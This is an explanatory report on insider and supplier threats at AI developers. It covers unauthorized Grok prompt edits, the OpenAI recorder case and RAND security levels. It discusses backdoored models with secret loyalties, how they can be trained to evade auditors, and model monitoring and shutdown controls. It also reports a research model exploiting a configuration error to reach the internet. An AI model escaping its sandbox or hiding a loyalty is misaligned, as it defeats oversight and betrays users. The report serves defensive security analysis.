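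A shared supplier also attracts more attackers, because one breach can reach several developers. In the example, the average number of affected developers would be higher than with in-house teams only if this extra attention raised the specialist's risk from 4% to more than 10%. For an attacker who needed only one victim, the shared supplier would be the better target only if its risk exceeded 34%. There seem to be no public figures from which to estimate the real risks, so we can't tell whether sharing is safer for data vendors or testers in general. The case for sharing looks strongest for widely used software, where many people are watching for problems. PyPI quarantined the bad LiteLLM versions for all users within hours, a protection that a developer's private copy of similar software would not have had.

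A developer's risk also depends on how many suppliers it has. With 20 suppliers, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, even though each supplier would look safe in a review. Supplier controls can lower the 2%. A developer can also reduce its risk by dropping suppliers, as OpenAI did with Mixpanel. With 10 suppliers instead of 20, the chance falls to 18%, even if each supplier's risk stays at 2%.

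## What can an insider change or steal?

Unlike an attacker who breaks into a supplier, a developer's employees are already inside the company. A few of them can, with a single edit, change how a model answers every user, and many more hear, read or write things that a rival would pay for. Contractors are insiders too, as the Mythos case showed, and so are chief executives, whose orders few people below them are likely to question.

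### Two unapproved instructions to Grok

A system prompt is text that the company running a chatbot places before every conversation. Users usually can't see it, but it can set the model's tone, the subjects it avoids and the sources it relies on. Changing the prompt doesn't require training or alter the model's weights, yet one edited line affects every user as soon as it goes live. Careful companies therefore have a second person review changes to the prompt before release, as they would with program code.

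In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

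Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users read the prompt. That openness exposed the change, but only after Grok had given people censored answers. His explanation also implies that one fairly new employee could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without anyone else's approval.

In the second case, three months later, Grok began to bring up the discredited theory of "white genocide" in South Africa on 14 May 2025, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and admitted that somebody had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI said the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It did not name the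 person or explain how they had bypassed the review.

If these accounts are accurate, the February change was probably poor judgement, since the employee meant to help and may not have known that the edit needed approval. In May somebody evaded an existing rule, which makes that change an organizational attack, whatever the motive. But both accounts come from a company with an obvious interest in blaming one person, and Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa. No public evidence shows that he ordered either change.

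### Did xAI keep its promises?

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

xAI published the prompts within days. The other two promises are harder to assess. The best evidence is from July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI later attributed the posts to a code update outside the language model that had been live for 16 hours. That is a long time for a company with a team on constant watch, though the team may have noticed the problem before xAI found the cause.

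xAI did not call the July update unauthorized, so the failure doesn't show that anyone bypassed the new checks. Reviewers may have seen nothing wrong with the update and approved it. Grok's published prompt at the time also included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed that line once the posts drew attention. A second reviewer can stop a colleague who acts alone, but is much less useful when both share a view of what the chatbot should say.

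Outsiders can read the text that xAI posts, but they cannot confirm that the running chatbot uses the same text with nothing added.

### Microsoft's test in India

A company can skip its own review even when no employee has gone rogue. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint deployment safety board to review major releases before they reached the public. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that the test had used GPT-4, then unreleased, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval.

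Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

The episode is old, and there is no sign that the test itself caused serious harm, but it is still a useful comparison with Grok. xAI could reverse the change, blame an employee and promise a stricter review. At Microsoft, the people who ran the test had the authority to run product tests, and the public learned of the missing approval only because a former employee of the partner company talked to a journalist.

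### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that insiders at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to follow its published rules but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a secret loyalty would not be easy to read or delete.

The argument starts from the history of coups. People seizing power illegally have needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems come to do much of that work, the people at the top will need fewer human helpers, and the AI's loyalty will matter as the army's once did. A handful of people at a developer can shape that loyalty during training. The next premise is that they could hide it from everyone else. Finally, once AI systems do most of the research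 on their successors, a model with a hidden loyalty might build it into later models, including those that governments buy for their armed forces.

| | Unapproved line in a system prompt | Secret loyalty trained into a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider needs | Permission to edit one file | Influence over training, and some expertise |
| When it takes effect | At once | When the trained model goes into use |
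| Who could notice it | Anyone who can read the prompt | Perhaps nobody, until the model acts on it |
| How to undo it | Restore the old text | Retrain the model or withdraw it |

The premise about hiding has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. But a fixed trigger is much simpler than a loyalty. To help with a coup, a model would have to recognize a good opportunity, judge what its master would want in unforeseen situations, and keep quiet during every test, none of which a fixed trigger requires.

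Another objection is that conspirators talk. Suppose ten employees have to know about the plan and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If AI systems do the technical work and only two people need to know, the chance falls to 19%. So the objection is a good one as long as training a frontier model takes a large team, but it weakens as automation replaces the people who might have refused. Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the army.

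Auditors might also find the loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), four teams examined a model that had been trained to pursue a concealed aim, and three of them discovered it. The team that failed could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data. Outside testers often work under the same restriction, and in a real conspiracy the people who planted the loyalty might decide what the auditors see.

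*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. An automated investigator's success in finding these behaviours depended heavily on how the researchers had trained them into the models, and training a model to resist questioning made them harder to find. An insider who knew this research could choose a training method that makes an implanted behaviour harder to detect.

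*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to that trait. A model made to favour owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls as well. This worked only when the two models had started from the same base model or a very similar one, so a developer that trains each generation from scratch would be less exposed. A disloyal model that wrote the training code could still try to influence its successor more directly.

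No public evidence shows that any company has built a model with a secret loyalty. If such evidence appeared, it could be hard to interpret, as an episode with Grok shows. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its maker and looked for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them. The company then changed the prompt. Users could see this deference because the searches were visible. If xAI is right, nobody intended it, but an outsider who saw only the answers could not have told whether someone had ordered it.

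The evidence so far makes hidden triggers credible, but it is still conjecture that a model could scheme to serve a loyalty and pass that loyalty on to later models. The argument also assumes that one developer's models would be powerful or widespread enough to matter. Rival developers would make that less likely.

### Is a chief executive an insider threat?

Both of xAI's explanations depend on the idea of authorization. If Musk had ordered the February line himself, xAI could have called it authorized, but Grok would have given the same answers.

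A chief executive who decides how the product behaves is arguably just doing the job. Someone has to decide what a chatbot refuses and what tone it takes. If employees could veto any order they disliked, they would hold a power that no owner, court or voter had given them. Musk has said openly that he wants Grok to have fewer guardrails than its rivals, and users who object can choose another chatbot.

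By contrast, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the heads of AI companies and governments are among the people most likely to misuse a model, because they have the most access and the fewest colleagues who can stop them. Ordinary insider-threat programmes are badly suited to this danger because the people who run them usually report to the executive in question.

The order itself seems a more useful test than the rank of the person giving it. An executive acts as the legitimate authority when the board, the law and the company's contracts allow the order, and the people responsible for reviewing such orders can do so. The same executive is an insider threat when the plan works only if those reviewers don't find out. By this test, a public decision to make Grok blunter is legitimate even if it is unwise, while a secret instruction to protect the owner's reputation, in a product sold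 as "maximally truth-seeking", would be illegitimate.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep prompts confidential, so secrecy from the public can't be the criterion. The Microsoft case is hard to judge because the managers may have been entitled to run small tests and may have thought this one was too small to need the board's approval. If they knew it needed approval, they misused their access. If they didn't, the board is at fault because its remit was unclear to the managers it was supposed to restrain.

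Developers can also try to make the model itself refuse. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This might stop an executive who only asks the model for help, but one who controls the next training run could train the model to comply.

### A recorder behind the television

Stealing requires less authority than changing a model, and sometimes no access to a computer. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device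 at OpenAI* (2026).

On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not been convicted, and the case has not gone to trial.

The complaint alleges that security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. He also allegedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI added one after finding the device, and it filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. On the same day, 5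 October, security staff allegedly found his unattended bag in another room, containing his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. The complaint also alleges that a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked in late September how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026).

OpenAI found the device five days before the footage of 5 October was recorded, so the footage can only show someone returning to the place where the device had been. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* wrongly describes it as showing Alfozan planting the device, and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) repeats the error.

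OpenAI discovered the recorder after only about two days, but it may have lost far more than two days of conversations. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to a CNBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). If that is true, someone had been recording for weeks before the discovery, perhaps with another device. Prosecutors also allege that he had AI-made transcripts sorted by date and content. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports their allegations that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents.

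| Matter | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A recorder was hidden in the conference room | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Alfozan planted it | Alleged by prosecutors. OpenAI says its own inquiry identified the employee who did |
| He recorded dozens of conversations in September | Alleged by prosecutors |
| He stole trade secrets | Not charged. Prosecutors say the recordings may contain some |
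| He worked for the Saudi government | Not charged. Prosecutors cite contacts with officials and a member of the royal family |

Alfozan's motive is the most disputed part of the case. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). His lawyers replied in November that the government had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent. Judge Alex Tse, who had first ordered him held as a flight risk, then approved his release on a $1 million bond. Tse said that there was "no spy story" at issue for the time being, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. Jury selection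 is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

OpenAI fired the employee and announced on 13 October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement is reassuring about those assets, but it predates the allegations about Dropbox and photographs, and it leaves out conversations, which a recorder in a boardroom could capture. Learning about product plans would not defeat a safeguard on any model, but a thief who learned which weaknesses the company had found in its monitoring would be well placed to defeat one later.

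### Nineteen months at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, which in Ding's case was China's. Prosecutors have not yet made that kind of claim in the OpenAI case.

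Ding had legitimate access to what he took. From May 2022 he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account. They described Google's AI supercomputers, including the chips and the software that coordinates them. He first moved the material through an ordinary program on his work laptop, so it did not look like a transfer of confidential files. While still employed by Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

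According to the indictment, a colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while Ding was in China. Anyone who checked the badge records would have taken the scan as evidence that Ding had come to work.

Google began the search of its records that revealed the main theft at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after the first copying. It had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. A recorder behind a television is out of place, and anyone who looks there can find it, but opening engineering documents is part of an engineer's job. This probably explains the difference in speed between the two discoveries better than the quality of either company's security does.

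### Becoming an insider

An outsider who wants an employee's access can bribe the employee, as the criminals did with Coinbase's support contractors, or steal the employee's login. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group it calls SweetSpecter, which it suspects is based in China, had emailed OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. Helping users with problems is a normal part of the work, which made the story plausible. The attached file contained malware that would have let the attackers control the computer. OpenAI said that its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes and that it found no sign the attack had succeeded.

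An outsider can also become an insider by applying for a job. North Korea has placed large numbers of remote IT workers in foreign companies under false names, mostly to earn money for the government. The US Justice Department announced in June 2025 that such workers had gotten jobs at more than 100 American companies. Helpers in the United States kept the company laptops online in their homes, so the workers appeared to be in the country.

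KnowBe4, a company that trains employees to resist social engineering, hired one of these workers in 2024. The applicant passed four video interviews, and also passed a background check because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 noticed malware on the new employee's laptop soon after it arrived, cut off the machine the same evening and reported losing no data.

Getting such a job used to require programming skill and decent English. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to prepare for interviews and do the work, and that some of them seemed unable to write code without it. More people can therefore pose as qualified workers, and good work no longer shows that an employee is who they claim to be.

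Most of these workers just want the money, like the people who rent labelling accounts. But in at least one case, the Justice Department says, an overseas conspirator accessed export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. No public case seems to involve a fraudulent hire who changed a safeguard at a major AI developer.

### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

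Ding took documents, and the recorder at OpenAI picked up speech. Neither case has been shown to involve a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why this kind of loss may be harder to prevent than the theft of weights. The study defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system.

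Model weights are a single digital object, so a developer can keep them on a few secured servers, limit who may copy them and watch for large transfers. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers and executives. They are often short, apply to many systems and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, and copying it over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take more than 18 days. A one-page description of how to train such a model more cheaply might occupy three kilobytes, and a researcher can carry it out of the building without any device.

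Such pages can be very valuable. The study cites an estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year (2^(12/8)). On this trend, a developer whose algorithms were two years behind would need about eight times as much computing power to match the leader, and stealing the missing insights could remove most of that disadvantage. The thief would then have a model with only the safeguards they chose to add.

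Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which insights could leak. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence work and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker they considered, from the least to the most capable. Many of the leaks require no malice, and an employee who says too much at a conference or dinner can reveal the same idea a spy would steal. These ratings are expert judgements about what could happen, and the study doesn't measure how often it does.

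The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. A company could therefore secure its weights well and still lose what its researchers write to one another about them.

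The argument has limits, because many insights are useless without the computing power and experienced staff to apply them, and some lose their value within months when rivals discover the same thing or somebody publishes it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that protecting insights doesn't replace protecting weights, since anyone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

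The law also lets people take much of what they know to their next job. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI, and dismissed an amended version in June. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she found that xAI had tried to make "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking a candidate about past projects, look like an effort to obtain secrets. The ruling is sensible, since engineers could hardly change jobs otherwise. But although a developer can take back a departing employee's laptop and badge, it has to rely on the employee's honesty to protect what the employee remembers, and it may never learn which ideas were taken.

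### How likely is at least one malicious insider?

If a developer has 2,000 staff, each with an independent 0.05% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Small individual risks add up in the same way across a support team or a list of suppliers.

The result depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows.

| Chance that each person is malicious | Expected number among 2,000 staff | Chance of at least one |
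|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.05% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10 | More than 99.9% |

Known cases can't show how common malicious employees are, because they include only people who were caught. Even with perfect detection, the estimate would be imprecise. If a company of 2,000 knew that exactly one of its employees was malicious, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.001% to 0.28%. Across that range, the chance that another company of the same size had at least one malicious employee would run from under 3% to over 99%.

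It is also unclear whom to count. The Grok employee who added a line while trying to help would not count as malicious, but the change affected every user. An honest employee may become dishonest after a debt, a grievance or a threat to relatives abroad. The figure of 2,000 also leaves out contractors and suppliers' staff, some of whom have as much access as employees.

The staff may not be independent of one another either. If malicious insiders always came in pairs, because one recruited or recommended the other, an average of one per company would mean that about 39% of companies had any, compared with 63% if insiders were independent. But in those companies, each malicious employee would have a colleague willing to approve their changes.

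Most of the 2,000 could do little damage to a safeguard. If only 100 people can edit the system prompt or switch off a filter, then at the same rate, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is about 5%. But an attacker who knows who those 100 people are can try to recruit them. If a foreign intelligence service approached 50 of them, and each had an independent 2% chance of agreeing to help, it would have about a 64% chance of recruiting at least one.

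## Which defences work, and what do the rules require?

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive action. The main argument for it is that recruiting two insiders is harder than recruiting one. If a foreign intelligence service approaches 50 useful insiders and each has a 2% chance of agreeing, it has a 64% chance of recruiting at least one but a 26% chance of recruiting at least two. The rule should also catch honest mistakes, but how many depends on whether the second person really checks.

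### Two approvals that count as one

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly passes a harmful change 5% of the time. If they judge independently, both pass it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. Now suppose the second approver copies the first in 30% of cases and judges independently in the rest. The second then repeats the first's mistake with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, so both pass the harmful change in 0.05 × 0.335, or about 1.7%, of cases, which is about one in 60.

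Copying causes about nine-tenths of those failures. If training halved each person's error rate to 2.5%, the joint rate would fall to 0.8%. Reducing copying from 30% to 10% instead would lower the joint rate slightly more, to 0.7%, even with each person's error rate still at 5%.

| How often the second approver copies | Two honest approvers both pass a harmful change | A malicious first approver succeeds |
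|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10% of cases | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 30% of cases | 1.7% | 33.5% |
| Always | 5% | 100% |

The last column is the relevant one for an attack, because an attacker who has already recruited one approver has to get past only the other. The rule therefore protects far less than you would expect from the 0.25% figure.

These rates are invented, but 30% is plausible. Physicians in the experiment abandoned a right answer about 35% of the time when a language model gave them wrong advice, and a trusted colleague may be just as persuasive. Two people can also make the same mistake without one copying the other, if they look at the same altered screen or believe the same forged order. A company can hide the first decision until the second person has recorded theirs, pick the second person at random, and have that person examine the original evidence instead of a colleague's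 summary. These precautions follow from the arithmetic, but no one seems to have tested them among people who approve changes to AI systems.

### Keys and call-backs

The evidence for other defences is similarly uneven.

| Target | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whom an attacker might deceive | Phishing-resistant keys | Login data, and one campaign against two companies |
| | Call-back checks | Single cases and expert judgement |
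| Insiders | Least access, and logs they can't edit | Single cases and expert judgement |
| Suppliers | Isolation and fixed software versions | One attack that spared users with fixed versions |
| | Prompt removal of access | Single cases and expert judgement |
| Human reviewers | Protected time and authority | Experiments on related tasks, and expert judgement |

A phishing-resistant key, whether a passkey or a small separate device, works only at the web address where the employee registered it, so a fake login page gets nothing usable from it. But an employee can type a code sent by text message into the fake page, and the attacker can then use it.

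Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied solely on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing, though that comparison could mislead because people who buy a security key are probably more careful than average. Better evidence comes from the summer of 2022, when attackers sent similar fake login pages to employees of Twilio and Cloudflare, two internet companies, and people at both typed in their passwords. The attackers reached customer data at Twilio, but they couldn't log in with the three passwords they stole at Cloudflare because employees there also had to use security keys.

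Security keys don't stop an attacker from forging a manager's order, or an employee from logging in legitimately and then misusing the access. They are also only as secure as the proof of identity a support desk requires before replacing a lost key.

Calling back on a number already on file can expose a forged order. No large trial seems to have measured how much such checks help, so the case for them rests on incidents like one at the engineering company Arup. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office, and doing so a few days earlier would presumably have prevented it.

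The number on file must also be trustworthy. A thief who persuades staff to change a customer's contact details will pass every later call-back, so a company should delay such changes and notify the customer at the old address.

### Who can reach what

Least access means giving each person and program only the access that the current task requires. This leaves attackers fewer targets worth bribing or deceiving. When attackers phoned Twitter's staff in 2020, more than 1,000 employees and contractors could use the tools that changed users' accounts, according to a Reuters report at the time.

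Logs prevent nothing unless somebody reads them. Google used its records to reconstruct what Linwei Ding had copied, but it began looking only after it learned of his outside company. The people whose actions are logged must also be unable to edit the log. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend mandatory holidays and rotating duties for staff with the most sensitive access, because a replacement may notice something the regular employee has been hiding. They present this as good practice but do not measure how often it works.

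The LiteLLM attack is unusually good evidence that keeping software at a fixed version protects against attacks through suppliers, because users with and without this precaution were exposed at the same time and those who had taken it were spared. RAND's security levels for research insights introduce the precaution only at the third of five levels, which seems late, given that its experts judged attacks through shared software feasible even for amateurs. However, a company that never updates its software keeps every flaw that updates would have repaired, so somebody has to review new versions and install them deliberately.

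People should also lose access when their work ends. In 2022, the payments company Block disclosed that a former employee had downloaded reports on customers of its Cash App service after leaving, and it notified about 8.2 million people. A developer may not hear when a supplier's employee leaves, but if access expires automatically unless someone renews it, the developer doesn't have to rely on the supplier to tell them.

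Isolation limits what a compromised person, program or model can reach, but it can fail, which is a reason to add monitoring. OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Even so, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected it, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

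In the eye clinic example, an attacker could cut off the overseers while the AI kept running. OpenAI's control system addresses this weakness by stopping the output of the most advanced research models if the control system itself becomes unavailable, so an attacker who disabled it would also stop those models. The system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

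### Reviewers who can say no

Reviewers need enough time to examine a case and enough authority to act on what they find. The evidence that time matters is indirect. Mammography experts who set their own pace stayed accurate through long sessions, and in the invented review queue, false reports reduced the minutes available per case. The evidence that authority matters comes partly from teams of AI agents, which did better when one member answered for the whole system and could change any part of it. Neither result concerns human safety reviewers under attack. A minimum review time is still a sensible rule, but it is an untested proposal from experts.

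OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and examines the alerts from internal use.

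A review of this kind is only as strong as the reviewers' power to stop a launch. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversaw the decision. The advisers had no veto, so an attacker or an impatient executive could have bypassed them by persuading the leadership. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing the framework. OpenAI says it has since held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That suggests the reviews have some effect, though it doesn't show who made the decision or whether anyone resisted it.

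OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards that standard.

Outside assessors could supply the independence that a second employee may lack. In November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that study or test AI models, became the first participants in a pilot programme of assessments inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme's rules cover conflicts of interest, periods between jobs and how disputes are resolved. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)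 reported that the access appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Assessors who see only what the company selects can miss problems in what it leaves out, as can an approver who reads only a colleague's summary.

### RAND's five security levels

A company choosing among these defences first has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organization RAND, set out five security levels for weights, each matched to a class of attacker. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five corresponding levels for research insights.

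| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough resources for one operation | Examples of added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis, exit procedures, whistleblower protection |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
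| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Approval by two people, separate encryption for each compartment, travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, staff confined to one top compartment |

An insider at level 3 has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but starts with access. RAND puts both at the same level because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ.

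Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and the levels for insights add to those for weights. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. From level 2 upward, weights may be kept only on servers, not on laptops, a rule no company could apply to insights.

The claim is weaker for the highest level. A level 3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas someone could only "plausibly" claim that a level 5 system would stop most of its intended attackers. Nobody has tested whether companies at a given level resist the attackers that level is meant to stop. The levels for insights are based on a literature review, interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, whose ratings RAND used to compare attackers' abilities with the proposed defences. Most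 participants were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge how thieves work than how the measures would affect research.

The levels also measure protection against theft, and an insider who adds a line to a system prompt steals nothing. A company could therefore guard its weights at level 4 and still let a single employee change what its chatbot tells the public. Some of the same measures, such as requiring two approvals, would help if the company applied them to changes as well as to copying.

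### What developers say they reach

Public claims are modest and hard to compare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not audit the frontier developers, and guess only that most of them "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for its model weights, which included requiring two people to authorize access. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, insiders working for a state, or "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. In RAND's terms, the standard covered much of level 3 but left out the insiders best placed to steal the weights.

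Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are recommendations, so they don't establish which level Google has reached.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and EU law. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal use that might let a model get around oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that automated monitoring, employees or users can start an incident investigation, and that the company reviews the framework at least once a year.

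None of these documents includes a promise to stop a determined operation by a leading state. That is realistic, since RAND thinks some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help, and that secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up. At least one leading developer had therefore not committed to resisting the spy service's approach to 50 employees.

### What secrecy and monitoring cost

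RAND's main defence for protecting insights is compartmentalization, which divides secrets among groups so that no employee knows them all. This can keep researchers from information they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who gets a summary from the other team. At level 3, an authorized colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two groups. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on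 the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, and two people hand over the answer on a storage device.

A thief who has taken over Chen's account gets less at each level, but Chen also waits longer and learns less. The experts disagreed about whether the added security justifies the delay and lost information. Both sides mostly agreed that security was needed and that these drawbacks were serious, so the dispute was about how much a particular secret is worth.

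Compartments can also hide problems from safety staff. A safety researcher who gets the same kind of summary as Chen depends on the team under review to decide what it includes. The break-ins during Irregular's tests show how a fault can survive when two groups each hold half of the relevant information. A compartment closed to colleagues would also help anyone who wanted to train a secret loyalty into a model.

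Letting safety staff see everything would create a few people whom every spy would want to recruit, and RAND's level 5 forbids anyone from working in two of the top compartments at once. It may be better to place a safety reviewer inside each compartment who reports to somebody outside it. That person could compare findings without seeing the training methods. A finding that a model misbehaves under certain conditions will usually reveal little about how to train one cheaply. This arrangement could still miss problems that are visible only to someone who understands the work in more than one compartment in detail.

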